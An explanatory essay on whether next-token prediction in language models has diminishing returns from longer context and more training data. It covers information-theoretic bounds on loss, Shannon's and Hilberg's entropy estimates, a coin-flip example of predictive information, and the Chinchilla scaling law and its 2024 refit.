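# Whether next-token prediction has bounded returns from longer context and more training data

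## What next-token prediction is and what a bound on its returns would mean

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers train large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model receives a stretch of text and estimates which token, usually a word or part of a word, comes next. For years developers have improved these estimates by supplying more text, both during training and in the single input that a model processes before it responds, and the models have become far more capable over that time. Whether this improvement can continue is disputed. One side holds that text contains only so much to predict, so the returns from more of it must run out.

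### How a model scores a sentence

Software cuts the input into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers, in which each position can use information from the positions before it. At the last position, it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which can have 200,000 entries. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, which makes them positive and add up to one. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

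The probabilities also let us measure how predictable text is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied this in English by having people guess the next letter. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeats the experiment with a language model, which has the advantage of giving a probability for every option rather than a single guess.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives these (invented) probabilities to the words that actually came next:

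| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The average of the last column, 2.765, is the model's loss on the sentence, measured in nats per token. Papers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, here about 16, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among 16 tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one, the lowest possible values.

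With logarithms to base 2, the same sum is in bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, shows that it is the smallest number of bits that can store the text for someone who has the same model, so better prediction means better compression. Greene tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models on news articles published about a year after the models were released. The standard compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers, needed 0.80, a 4-billion model 0.66 and a 14-billion model 0.60. These figures leave out the storage for the model itself, which for a small file is much larger than the savings. On *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely private language, the largest model needed 1.87 bits per byte.

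So a loss is always measured on a particular text, and it also depends on how the software splits that text into tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that figures from different families of models are hard to compare, and differences in tokenization are one reason.

### Text in the input and text in training

A model can be given more text in two ways. One is through pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers start with random values for the weights, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. They run the model over a very large body of text, compute its loss, and adjust the weights to make the text slightly more probable. This text is the training data, and the resulting model is called a base model. After training, the model no longer has access to the data. It retains only what is stored in the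 weights, which stay the same for every user and every question.

Context is the text a model receives as input when it predicts the next token. Context length is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and the context window is the maximum it accepts. The context does not change the model's weights, so it affects only predictions made from that input.

In the chocolate example, if the context includes the writer's mention two pages earlier that she works in a sweet shop, the model might raise the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.20. Its loss on the sentence would then drop from 2.765 to about 2.0. Training on more statements of what people like can help the model predict every such sentence slightly better, whoever wrote it. But the model can't learn this writer's job from other people's sentences. Longer context and more training data also interact, because a model learns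 how to use a clue from two pages back only during training.

Post-training covers the later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants during post-training, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. In Raschka's division of labor, a useful first approximation, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge to a job. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on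 a very large corpus.

### Why returns might run out

Even a reader who knows everything that could bear on the sentence "I really like ...", including the writer's habits and mood, may not be able to tell which word comes next. If the true chances are 0.5 for "chocolate", 0.3 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "rain", a predictor does best by giving exactly those chances, and its average loss is then 1.03 nats. A predictor that gives each word a chance of one third has an average loss of 1.10 nats. The difference of 0.07 is excess loss, which a better model could remove. The other 1.03 remains because the writer could have continued in several ways, and no amount of context or training data can remove it.

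Splitting Infinity's *On AI Scaling* adds that a model's lowest possible loss may be higher than the entropy of the text (its irreducible unpredictability). For example, a dataset could have an entropy of 2 bits per token, while the best weights that the model's design permits only reduce the loss to 2.1.

For running text the same reasoning takes a more general form. Write *L* for a model's loss, *H*ₙ for the lowest loss that any predictor could reach from *n* earlier tokens, and *H*∞ for the value that *H*ₙ approaches as the context grows without limit. Information theory guarantees, under mild conditions, that this limit exists. Then

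*L* = *H*∞ + (*H*ₙ − *H*∞) + (*L* − *H*ₙ).

*H*∞ is the floor on the loss. The first bracket is the extra loss from seeing only *n* tokens, which longer context reduces. The second is the extra loss from imperfect learning, which more training data or a better model reduces. Suppose that the loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.6. More context and more training data can then reduce the loss by at most 0.4 nats per token combined. Because the total reduction is limited, the gain from each further unit must shrink towards zero.

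This arithmetic doesn't establish how soon returns start to shrink. The argument that they shrink early rests on two observations about language. First, useful clues tend to be nearby. The grammar of the sentence, the subject of the paragraph and the names of the people in the scene are mostly within the last page, and a page from two hundred pages back tends to confirm what the last page already showed. *Explaining Context Length Scaling and Bounds for Language Models* (2025) builds a theory on the assumption that the information an ideal model can draw from context approaches a finite limit, so lengthening an already long context has less and less effect. Second, the more text a laboratory has collected, the more the next batch resembles what it already has. A model learns much less about football reports from the ten-thousandth report of a match than from the tenth.

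Together, these points make a serious argument that a system that learns by predicting text should level off. There is a limit to how well text can be predicted, nearby words supply most of the information that helps predict it, and further text mostly repeats that information. The essay *Scaling hypothesis* sets out the opposing position, that neural networks will get ever more intelligent as growing computing resources allow larger networks and more varied experience.

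Nobody has located the floor on loss, which is the weak point in the case for bounded returns. Some floor must exist because loss can't go below zero, but it matters to a laboratory only if it is close to current loss. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties of using perplexity to set limits on AI development.

### A floor, shrinking gains and a ceiling on capability

The conclusion that models should level off also depends on treating limits on loss as limits on capability. A floor in loss is a property of the text, and shrinking gains mean that loss falls by less with each addition of context or training data. The two together don't imply a limit on what systems can do.

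A toy example shows the gap. In a hypothetical body of worked mathematics, nine tokens in ten are choices of wording and one in ten is a step that is either right or wrong. The wording adds an irreducible 1.0 nat to the average loss. The steps follow from the earlier text, so a perfect predictor would have zero loss on them. We assume that a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the other steps, and that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

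| Probability of a right step | Average loss | Steps completed with even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.01054 | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 1.00101 | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 1.00010 | about 693 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00001 | about 6,931 |

The loss never falls below 1.0, and the improvement from each row to the next is about a tenth of the previous improvement. If each row also takes more additional training data than the last, the improvement per unit of data shrinks even faster. Someone who looked only at the loss would see a plateau, even though the length of the problem that the model can solve grows tenfold with every row, without limit.

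This example shows only what is possible, since real errors are not independent and real models can sometimes check their work. It also leaves out the cost of training, which could support the opposite conclusion. The LessWrong essay *larger language models may disappoint you* considers the possibility that most of the abilities people care about depend on the last small reduction in loss toward the entropy of text, a difference too small to detect without vastly larger test sets. Nobody could then afford the training needed to reach those abilities, so capability would have a hard ceiling in practice even though it had none in principle. Interconnects' *Metaphors for what scaling may solve* reaches a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. It argues that although laboratories work ever harder for smaller drops in loss, the last few tokens that a model gets wrong can decide whether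 it solves a hard problem.

In real models, neither loss nor skill is a reliable guide to the other. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that loss can fall smoothly while performance on individual tasks rises, stalls or even gets worse, and that averaging loss over tokens hides information about which will happen. Human performance is also a poor reference point for interpreting loss. *On the generalization ability of next-token-prediction pretraining* cites 2022 experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues in which language models were consistently better than people at predicting the next token. The models of that time were still far behind people at most intellectual work.

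Capability can also rise with little or no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A single pair could be a fluke, but *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) looks at 19 reasoning models with public weights. It estimates that, at a fixed base-model perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a composite of many benchmarks) rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best such models overall. This evidence suggests that a bound on the returns from next-token prediction would slow progress in the systems built on it, perhaps a good deal, but would not stop it.

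A shrinking gain per unit of input doesn't determine how fast loss falls from year to year, because laboratories can add more units each year or find better ways to use them. For example, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's own figures that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

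### Who needs the answer

A bound on next-token prediction matters to forecasters of AI progress because some of them infer ability from loss. Dynomight's *First principles on AI scaling* begins by using scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, to guess how much better models will get at predicting words. A floor on loss close to current levels would limit the improvement such a forecast could predict. It would matter less to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who find it plausible in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

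Whether returns are bounded matters to laboratories because they have to divide their spending among collecting text, lengthening context windows, improving the model's design and post-training, and the returns on each differ. Patel and Han (2026) argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that the split between gains from data and gains from better models has big implications for the economics of these companies. The question has also mattered to regulators and rival companies since November 2026, when Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to capability based partly on perplexity.

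The evidence comes from proofs about entropy, measurements of how much distant words help prediction in real books and code, experiments that train models on different amounts of text, tests of trained models on long inputs, and the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have released.

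## What information theory says about longer context

The floor on loss and the shrinking gains from longer context both follow from a short argument in probability theory that does not depend on neural networks. The argument leaves open almost everything a laboratory would want to know, including how long a context can grow before further gains become negligible.

### Why the gains must tend to zero

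The conditional entropy *H*ₙ is the lowest loss possible with *n* earlier tokens. With *n* = 0, even a perfect predictor can use only each token's overall frequency. Shannon calculated the first few values for a 26-letter alphabet in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Uncertainty is 4.14 bits per letter with letter frequencies alone, 3.56 with one preceding letter, and about 3.3 with two.

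The proof that such a series converges has four steps. It assumes that the text is stationary, meaning that a given string of tokens is equally likely to appear at any position.

1. A predictor that sees *n* + 1 tokens can ignore the oldest one and make the same forecast as a predictor that sees *n*. Its best loss therefore can't be higher. Stationarity makes the comparison fair, since the best loss from *n* tokens is the same everywhere in the text. So *H*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *H*ₙ.
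2. Loss can't go below zero, so *H*ₙ ≥ 0.
3. A series that never rises and never goes below zero must approach a limit. That limit is the floor, *H*∞, also known as the entropy rate.
4. The gain from the *n*th token of context is *H*ₙ₋₁ − *H*ₙ. When we add up the first *n* gains, the terms in the middle cancel and leave *H*₀ − *H*ₙ, which is at most *H*₀ − *H*∞. Numbers that are never negative and have a finite sum must tend to zero.

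For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, *H*₀ is at most ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats. No amount of context can reduce the average loss by more than that, so at most about 12,200 individual tokens of context can each reduce it by 0.001 nats or more. The gains from repeatedly doubling the context, from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, from 2,000 to 4,000 and so on, also have a finite sum, so the loss can't fall by a fixed amount per doubling forever.

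The gains don't have to shrink steadily, though. If the data are streams of random digits, each repeating exactly every 1,000 digits, the first 999 digits of context don't reduce the loss, which stays at ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The thousandth reduces it to zero. Anyone who stopped measuring at 900 digits would see a flat line and conclude that the stream was noise. Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, treat this as a general problem in which an observer who misses a regularity mistakes it for randomness. A measured plateau therefore gives only an upper limit on the floor, which may be much lower.

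### Where real documents break the assumptions

Real documents are not stationary. A report, for example, opens with a title and ends with references. Only long documents have a 50,000th token, so comparing early tokens with late ones also compares different kinds of writing. Part of the proof still holds if we fix the target tokens and vary only how much of the preceding text the predictor sees. An ideal predictor can't do worse with 2,000 tokens of context than with 1,000, whatever the distribution. But the infinite limit can't be taken literally, because a document has a first page. Any earlier context has to come from elsewhere, such as the other files in a project or the writer's earlier letters.

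Dębowski (2011) points out in *Excess entropy in natural language* that entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of a text, and thinks it impossible to say which distribution is the right one for natural language. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) traces Shannon's theory to the idea that human utterances are a typical sample of a stationary *ergodic* process. In an ergodic process, one sufficiently long sample reveals the statistics of the whole source. A library isn't like that, since a Finnish novel doesn't reveal the letter frequencies of Portuguese, however long it is. The convergence proof doesn't need ergodicity, but the lack of ergodicity is one of the main reasons context helps.

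The proof covers only an ideal predictor. A real model may handle long inputs so badly that its loss rises with context, which would not contradict the proof.

### A coin of unknown bias

Coin flips show how the gains from longer context can vanish while the total value of the past keeps growing. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and an observer who doesn't know it predicts each flip in turn. After *n* flips with *k* heads, the observer's best estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

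Before the first flip, the estimate is one half and the expected loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. After one flip, the observer gives the side that came up a 2/3 chance of coming up again, and the expected loss is 0.637. The first two flips match with probability 2/3, in which case the estimate for that side is 3/4 and the expected loss is 0.562. Otherwise the estimate returns to one half and the expected loss to 0.693. The average expected loss after two flips is 0.606.

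The floor is 0.5 nats, averaged across all possible biases, because the flips are random even to an observer who knows the bias exactly. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for any number of flips, n, and shows that the excess over the floor approaches 1/(2*n), so doubling the number of flips halves the excess. The table applies this formula and includes a running total of the excess.

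| Flips seen | Expected loss on next flip | Excess over the floor | Total excess on flips so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.137 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.606 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.539 | 0.039 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.0005 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5000005 | 0.0000005 | 6.49 |

After 1,000 flips, further context barely improves the prediction of the next flip. Yet the last column keeps rising without limit, by about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in flips, because more flips always allow a more precise estimate of the bias. *n* flips determine the bias to within roughly 1/√*n*, and stating a number to that precision takes about ½ ln *n* nats.

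The *gains* add up to 0.193 nats, the distance from the first row to the floor, but the sum of the *excesses* is infinite. The second sum matters for the value of context because a predictor can use the same context many times. Learning about the coin from the first 1,000 flips slightly improves the forecast of every later flip.

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby formalize this as predictive information, which measures how much a past of length *n* reveals about the entire future. They prove that it equals the running total of excess loss, so the first 1,000 flips provide 3.04 nats of information about all future flips combined. If the source has *K* unknown parameters instead of one, the total grows as (*K*/2) ln *n*.

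As the past becomes infinitely long, the total approaches what Crutchfield and Feldman call the excess entropy, which may be finite or infinite. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) calls it "the cost of amnesia", meaning the extra loss a predictor would have if it forgot everything and had to start again.

Bialek and colleagues also derive what they call a law of diminishing returns. Predictive information always grows more slowly than the amount of data, so the useful share of the information an observer collects tends to zero, even when the useful total is unlimited. A thousand flips contain about 503 nats of information, of which 3.04, or 0.6 percent, help predict future flips. For a million flips, the share is about 0.001 percent.

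### How far back the useful text lies

Text could behave quite differently from a coin. The table compares three kinds of source.

| Source | Excess loss after *n* tokens | Running total of excess |
|---|---|---|
| Each token depends on at most the last *R* tokens | Zero once *n* reaches *R* | Finite |
| *K* unknown parameters (the coin has one) | About *K*/(2*n*) | Grows as (*K*/2) ln *n* |
| Power law with exponent *a* between 0 and 1 | Proportional to 1/*n*ᵃ | Grows as *n*¹⁻ᵃ |

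In the first row, the gains stop completely. Riechers and colleagues give the example of a random sequence of zeros and ones in which two ones never occur in a row. The previous digit contains all the useful information, so a second digit of context adds nothing. In the last row, the gains continue indefinitely. Doubling the context removes 29 percent of the remaining excess if the exponent is 0.5 and 7 percent if it is 0.1, however long the context already is.

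Bialek and colleagues produced all three patterns by simulating chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighboring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer could learn the current value from the recent past. The third also had random links between distant spins. The total entropy of a block of spins grew almost in a straight line in every chain, so the plots looked much alike until the researchers subtracted that line. The remainder was constant in the first chain, logarithmic in the second and a power law in the third. Language presents the same difficulty, because the entropy that reflects how useful distant text is can be small compared with the entropy that comes from plain unpredictability.

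There are good reasons to expect text to fall outside the first row. One is that collections of text mix many sources. Riechers and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of up to about 100 coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, which they picked from a set with evenly spaced biases. The trained networks' loss matched the theoretical curve position by position, and with many coins in the set the average excess followed a power law. (When they tested the networks on a fair coin, the loss first went up, because the early flips suggested a bias that wasn't there. More context improves the average over all texts but can mislead on a particular one.)

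In another of their experiments, half of the sequences mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and the other half "Mr. Wonka", among filler words. Once a surname had appeared, the network could predict it after the next "Mr." A recurrent network, whose design is quite different from a transformer's, had nearly the same loss at each position, which suggests that the gain from context came from the data and not from the transformer. Internet text is a much richer mixture, and a reader gradually works out its language, genre, author and attitude. Some of these are obvious after a word, while others take many pages. Riechers and colleagues add that nested grammatical structure can also produce a power law, even in text from a single source.

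*Large language models and the entropy of English* points out that if no token depended on anything more than *R* tokens back, the loss would stop falling once the context reached *R* tokens. If the loss keeps falling, either distant words affect each other directly or the whole text shares some hidden property, like the bias of the coin, that the reader estimates more precisely as the context grows.

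Another reason is that a source with finite memory can carry only a limited amount of information from the past into the future. Dębowski notes that for a source with *k* hidden states, the predictive information can't exceed the logarithm of *k*. A machine with a billion states could therefore carry at most 20.7 nats, however long it ran, which is less than the 27.6 nats needed to specify two random six-digit numbers. Any novel in which the characters keep their names and histories would seem to need more. Dębowski also proves a lower bound. If a text of length *n* repeatedly describes about *n*ᵝ independent facts, with β between 0 and 1, then the information shared by neighboring stretches of that length is at least about *n*ᵝ. Whether human writing meets the theorem's conditions is an empirical question, but they plausibly describe an encyclopedia.

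Knowing which row a source belongs to in the long run may still tell us little about texts of realistic length. Bialek and colleagues compare a power-law source with one that has a large but finite number of parameters, and find that the power-law source can hold less predictive information until the text is very long. For example, suppose one source's total predictive information grows as √*n* bits and the other source has 1,000 parameters. By the paper's formulas, the first overtakes the second only after about 190 million symbols.

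### Shannon's guessing game and Hilberg's line

Shannon was the first to test how the entropy of English depends on long context. Nobody in 1951 could tabulate the frequencies of 15-letter strings, so he used a person's knowledge of English. He took 100 random 15-letter passages from Dumas Malone's *Jefferson the Virginian* and asked a subject to guess each letter in turn until it was right. The subject had frequency tables and a dictionary to help. A further test gave the subject about 100 letters of preceding text.

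The number of guesses the subject needs measures the uncertainty about the next letter. A hypothetical twin who made exactly the same guesses could reconstruct the passage from the list of guess counts, so the letters can't contain more information than the counts do. This gives an upper bound on the conditional entropy, and Shannon derived a lower bound from the same counts. With 14 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 60 times in 100, and the bounds were 1.2 and 2.1 bits per letter. With about 100 letters, it was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

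Shannon concluded that effects reaching up to 100 letters reduce the entropy of ordinary literary English to about one bit per letter, and he warned that text may be even more predictable when structure across paragraphs and chapters is included. Later authors have generally read him as claiming that entropy per letter levels off as context grows. *Large language models and the entropy of English* describes him as seeing a plateau near 100 characters, and Bialek and colleagues write that he thought the convergence was rather quick. But Shannon doesn't use the word "plateau", and *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* reports that he was not convinced of any particular long-run behavior.

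Shannon's data couldn't have supported a plateau. He took no measurements beyond 100 letters of context, and none between 15 and 100, where the upper bound fell by 0.8 bits. His measurements at shorter contexts are noisy. The upper bound rises from 1.8 to 2.3 bits between 7 and 11 letters, although he had proved that it can't rise when the frequencies are exact.

In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the same dozen or so points with logarithmic scales on both axes. They lay close to a straight line, which suggested that the entropy of a block of *n* letters grows as the square root of *n*. The uncertainty about the next letter would then fall as 1/√*n*, so four times as much context would halve it. Hilberg supposed that this continues forever, which would make the floor zero.

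A zero floor is a startling conclusion. It means that someone who had read an infinite past could predict the next letter with certainty. Dębowski calls this an unrealistic assumption, and then adds in parentheses, "But we may be wrong." Most later work uses a weaker version, in which the block entropy is *hn* + *An*ᵝ. Here *h* is the floor, which can have any value, and *A* is a constant. The information that two neighboring blocks of length *n* share is twice the entropy of one block minus the entropy of both together:

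2(*hn* + *An*ᵝ) − (2*hn* + *A*(2*n*)ᵝ) = *A*(2 − 2ᵝ)*n*ᵝ.

The floor cancels out of the calculation of shared information. *L²M* (2025) points out that Hilberg's original conjecture implies this power law for shared information, but the converse doesn't hold. So even if distant text keeps improving predictions, that isn't evidence that the floor is zero.

Suppose the loss at 100 letters is 1 bit per letter. If that is the floor, the loss will still be 1 bit at 10,000 letters. Hilberg's original rule predicts 0.1 bits, and the weaker version with β of one half and a floor of 0.5 predicts 0.55. Shannon's experiment can't distinguish these predictions because all three agree at 100 letters. Researchers have since used language models to extend the measurements to about 10,000 characters, where the loss is often still falling, but much more slowly than Hilberg's rule implies.

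Other early evidence gave Hilberg some support. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* reports that Werner Ebeling and colleagues counted letter sequences in long texts such as *Moby Dick* and also found an exponent near one half, compared with about a quarter for classical music. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King had objected to related findings about distant letters, arguing that no Markov chain, a source in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, could produce such a power law. Bialek and colleagues reply that this objection assumes language is a Markov chain, which is the point in dispute.

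Estimates based on compression have also been unreliable. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) describes tests in which Dębowski estimated shared information from the size of compressed files. With the widely used Lempel–Ziv method, the estimates grew roughly as a power law for natural language, but they did the same for an artificial source with a fixed number of parameters, where growth should be logarithmic. A newer method found power-law growth for language and logarithmic growth for the artificial source. The newer method's results are better evidence for Hilberg's weaker claim, although *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) describes Hilberg's original estimate of the exponent as "very rough".

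Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, writes that nobody knows whether the entropy rate of natural language is above zero. She counts repeated strings in novels and finds that a power of the logarithm of length often fits the data at least as well as a power of length. In Margaret Pedler's novel *The Hermit of Far End*, for instance, the logarithmic form explained more than 97 percent of the variation and the power law 90 to 96 percent. However, the repeated strings in that book were no longer than about 60 characters, and the method measures a variant of entropy that gives extra weight to common strings. The finding gives more reason to distrust extrapolated power laws than to accept a particular alternative.

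### What the average loss hides

Even an exact curve of *H*ₙ would be a poor measure of how useful long context is, because *H*ₙ averages over all tokens, and most tokens don't depend on text thousands of tokens earlier.

A 10,000-token document might give a six-digit reference number near the beginning and repeat it 9,000 tokens later. For a predictor with access to only the last 8,000 tokens, a million numbers are equally likely, so its loss on the repeated number is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. A predictor with the whole document in context can copy the number with a loss close to zero. If the number counts as one token and nothing else changes, the average loss per token falls by 13.8/10,000, or about 0.0014 nats.

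A small drop in average loss can reflect a large practical gain or none. A fall of 0.0014 nats would be invisible on a graph of loss against context length, but it could come from the model going from a one-in-a-million chance of putting the right number on an invoice to near certainty, which matters to someone who needs that number. The same fall would also result if the model made every correct token about 0.14 percent more probable, which no user would notice.

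The example also shows that the convergence proof restricts the gains very little. Suppose longer context could reduce the average loss by only another 0.1 nats, and each doubling enabled one more such copy per 10,000 tokens. The gains could then continue for 72 doublings before reaching that limit, and a context that started at 10,000 tokens would by then be more than 10²⁵ tokens long.

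## How training data limits the context a model can use

Unlike an ideal predictor, a real model has to learn what earlier tokens imply about the next one from a finite amount of text. A long context window therefore does little for a model whose training data were too small to show how distant words are related. The usual formula for the effect of training data leaves out context, but a theory from 2026 includes it.

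### The standard formula for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed what is now the most widely used scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

*N* is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite training data. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the five constants by training more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitting the formula to their losses. They obtained *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

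Chinchilla, the model built to test these results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its size term is 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34 (about 4,870), or 0.083. Its data term is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 (about 2,520), or 0.163. Adding both to the formula's constant term, 1.69, gives a predicted loss of about 1.94 nats per token.

Ten times as much data would multiply the data term by 10 to the power −0.28, or 0.525, and would not change the other two terms. The loss would fall by 0.078 nats, making the average correct token about 8 percent more probable. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss by a further 0.041 nats. For a model of this size, no amount of additional data could lower the loss by more than 0.163 nats in total.

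The formula also explains why Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on only 300 billion tokens using about the same computing power. Gopher's size term is smaller, at 0.052, but its data term is 0.251, giving a predicted loss of 1.99.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted power laws with no floor. When data were the bottleneck, the whole loss fell in proportion to *D* to the power −0.095, where *D* is the number of training tokens, so each tenfold increase in data removed about 20 percent of the loss. They saw no sign of the trend bending, but pointed out that it must level off because language has some entropy. They also noticed that two of their trends would eventually contradict each other, because the loss they predicted from computing power would drop below the loss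 they predicted from the amount of data. This would happen at around a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 1.7 nats per token. They conjectured that the loss at this crossing point might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, but warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) separated the irreducible part of the loss from the part that further training could remove. Hoffmann and colleagues later revised the advice that followed from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws. Given ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor. They attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate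 schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

The 2022 coefficients had problems of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. Their refit gave

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. Rounding *b* from 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original paper's margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate.

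For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two sets of coefficients give these predictions:

| Training tokens | Data term, 2022 fit | Loss, 2022 fit | Data term, 2024 refit | Loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.163 | 1.937 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 14 trillion | 0.086 | 1.859 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
| 140 trillion | 0.045 | 1.818 | 0.014 | 1.913 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.773 | 0 | 1.899 |

The first tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by 0.078 nats under the original fit and by 0.043 under the refit. The two fits' values of *E*, the loss floor, differ by 0.13 nats, more than either reduction. The refit has a higher floor and approaches it faster, but the two curves look much alike over the range of the actual training runs.

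### What the fitted floor measures

The value of *E* depends on several things besides language, although Hoffmann and colleagues write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text" and people often quote it that way.

The lowest loss a model can reach depends partly on the choice of text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on a mixture of about 55 percent web pages, 30 percent books and smaller shares of news, code and Wikipedia. Their model Chinchilla had a loss of 0.34 bits per byte on code from GitHub, 0.68 on a collection of books and 1.03 on chat logs. A mixture with more code would presumably have a lower floor, even if the English text in it were no more predictable.

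Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Their tokens averaged 4.3 characters, so their guess of 1.7 nats per token is about 0.57 bits per character. If another tokenizer split the same text into tokens half as long, the same floor would be 0.85 nats per token. The two teams also used different text, so the closeness of 1.7 and 1.69 is not evidence that they found the same constant.

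*E* also depends on the length of the context window, though the formula has no term for it. Hoffmann and colleagues define *E* as the lowest possible loss when predicting from between zero and a fixed maximum number of earlier tokens. This is the average of the conditional entropies *H*ₙ over the positions in the window. It can't be lower than *H*∞, but a longer window could reduce it, so even a perfect estimate of *E* would not show where the returns from longer context end.

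The estimates are rough, partly because they depend on which models are in the sample. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the lowest loss for a given amount of computing power follows a slight curve on logarithmic scales, whereas a power law would give a straight line. Lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of their points gave different projections. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports a similar curve.

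Researchers also can't tell how much of an improvement came from extra data if every run uses, say, 20 tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal. The size and data terms then merge into (*A* + *B*/20ᵃ)/*N*ᵃ, and the losses determine only the sum in brackets. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in the 2020 formula.

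The equation's form is also an assumption. Adding the two terms implies that more data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) drops this assumption by raising the sum of the two terms to a further power. This formula had lower errors than the standard one in nearly all of the paper's tests. In the farthest extrapolations, the improvement ranged from slight to more than tenfold.

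Even when the form of the curve is settled, quite different curves can fit the same data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for coefficients that fit four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the fitting procedure stops short of the best fit. But in artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

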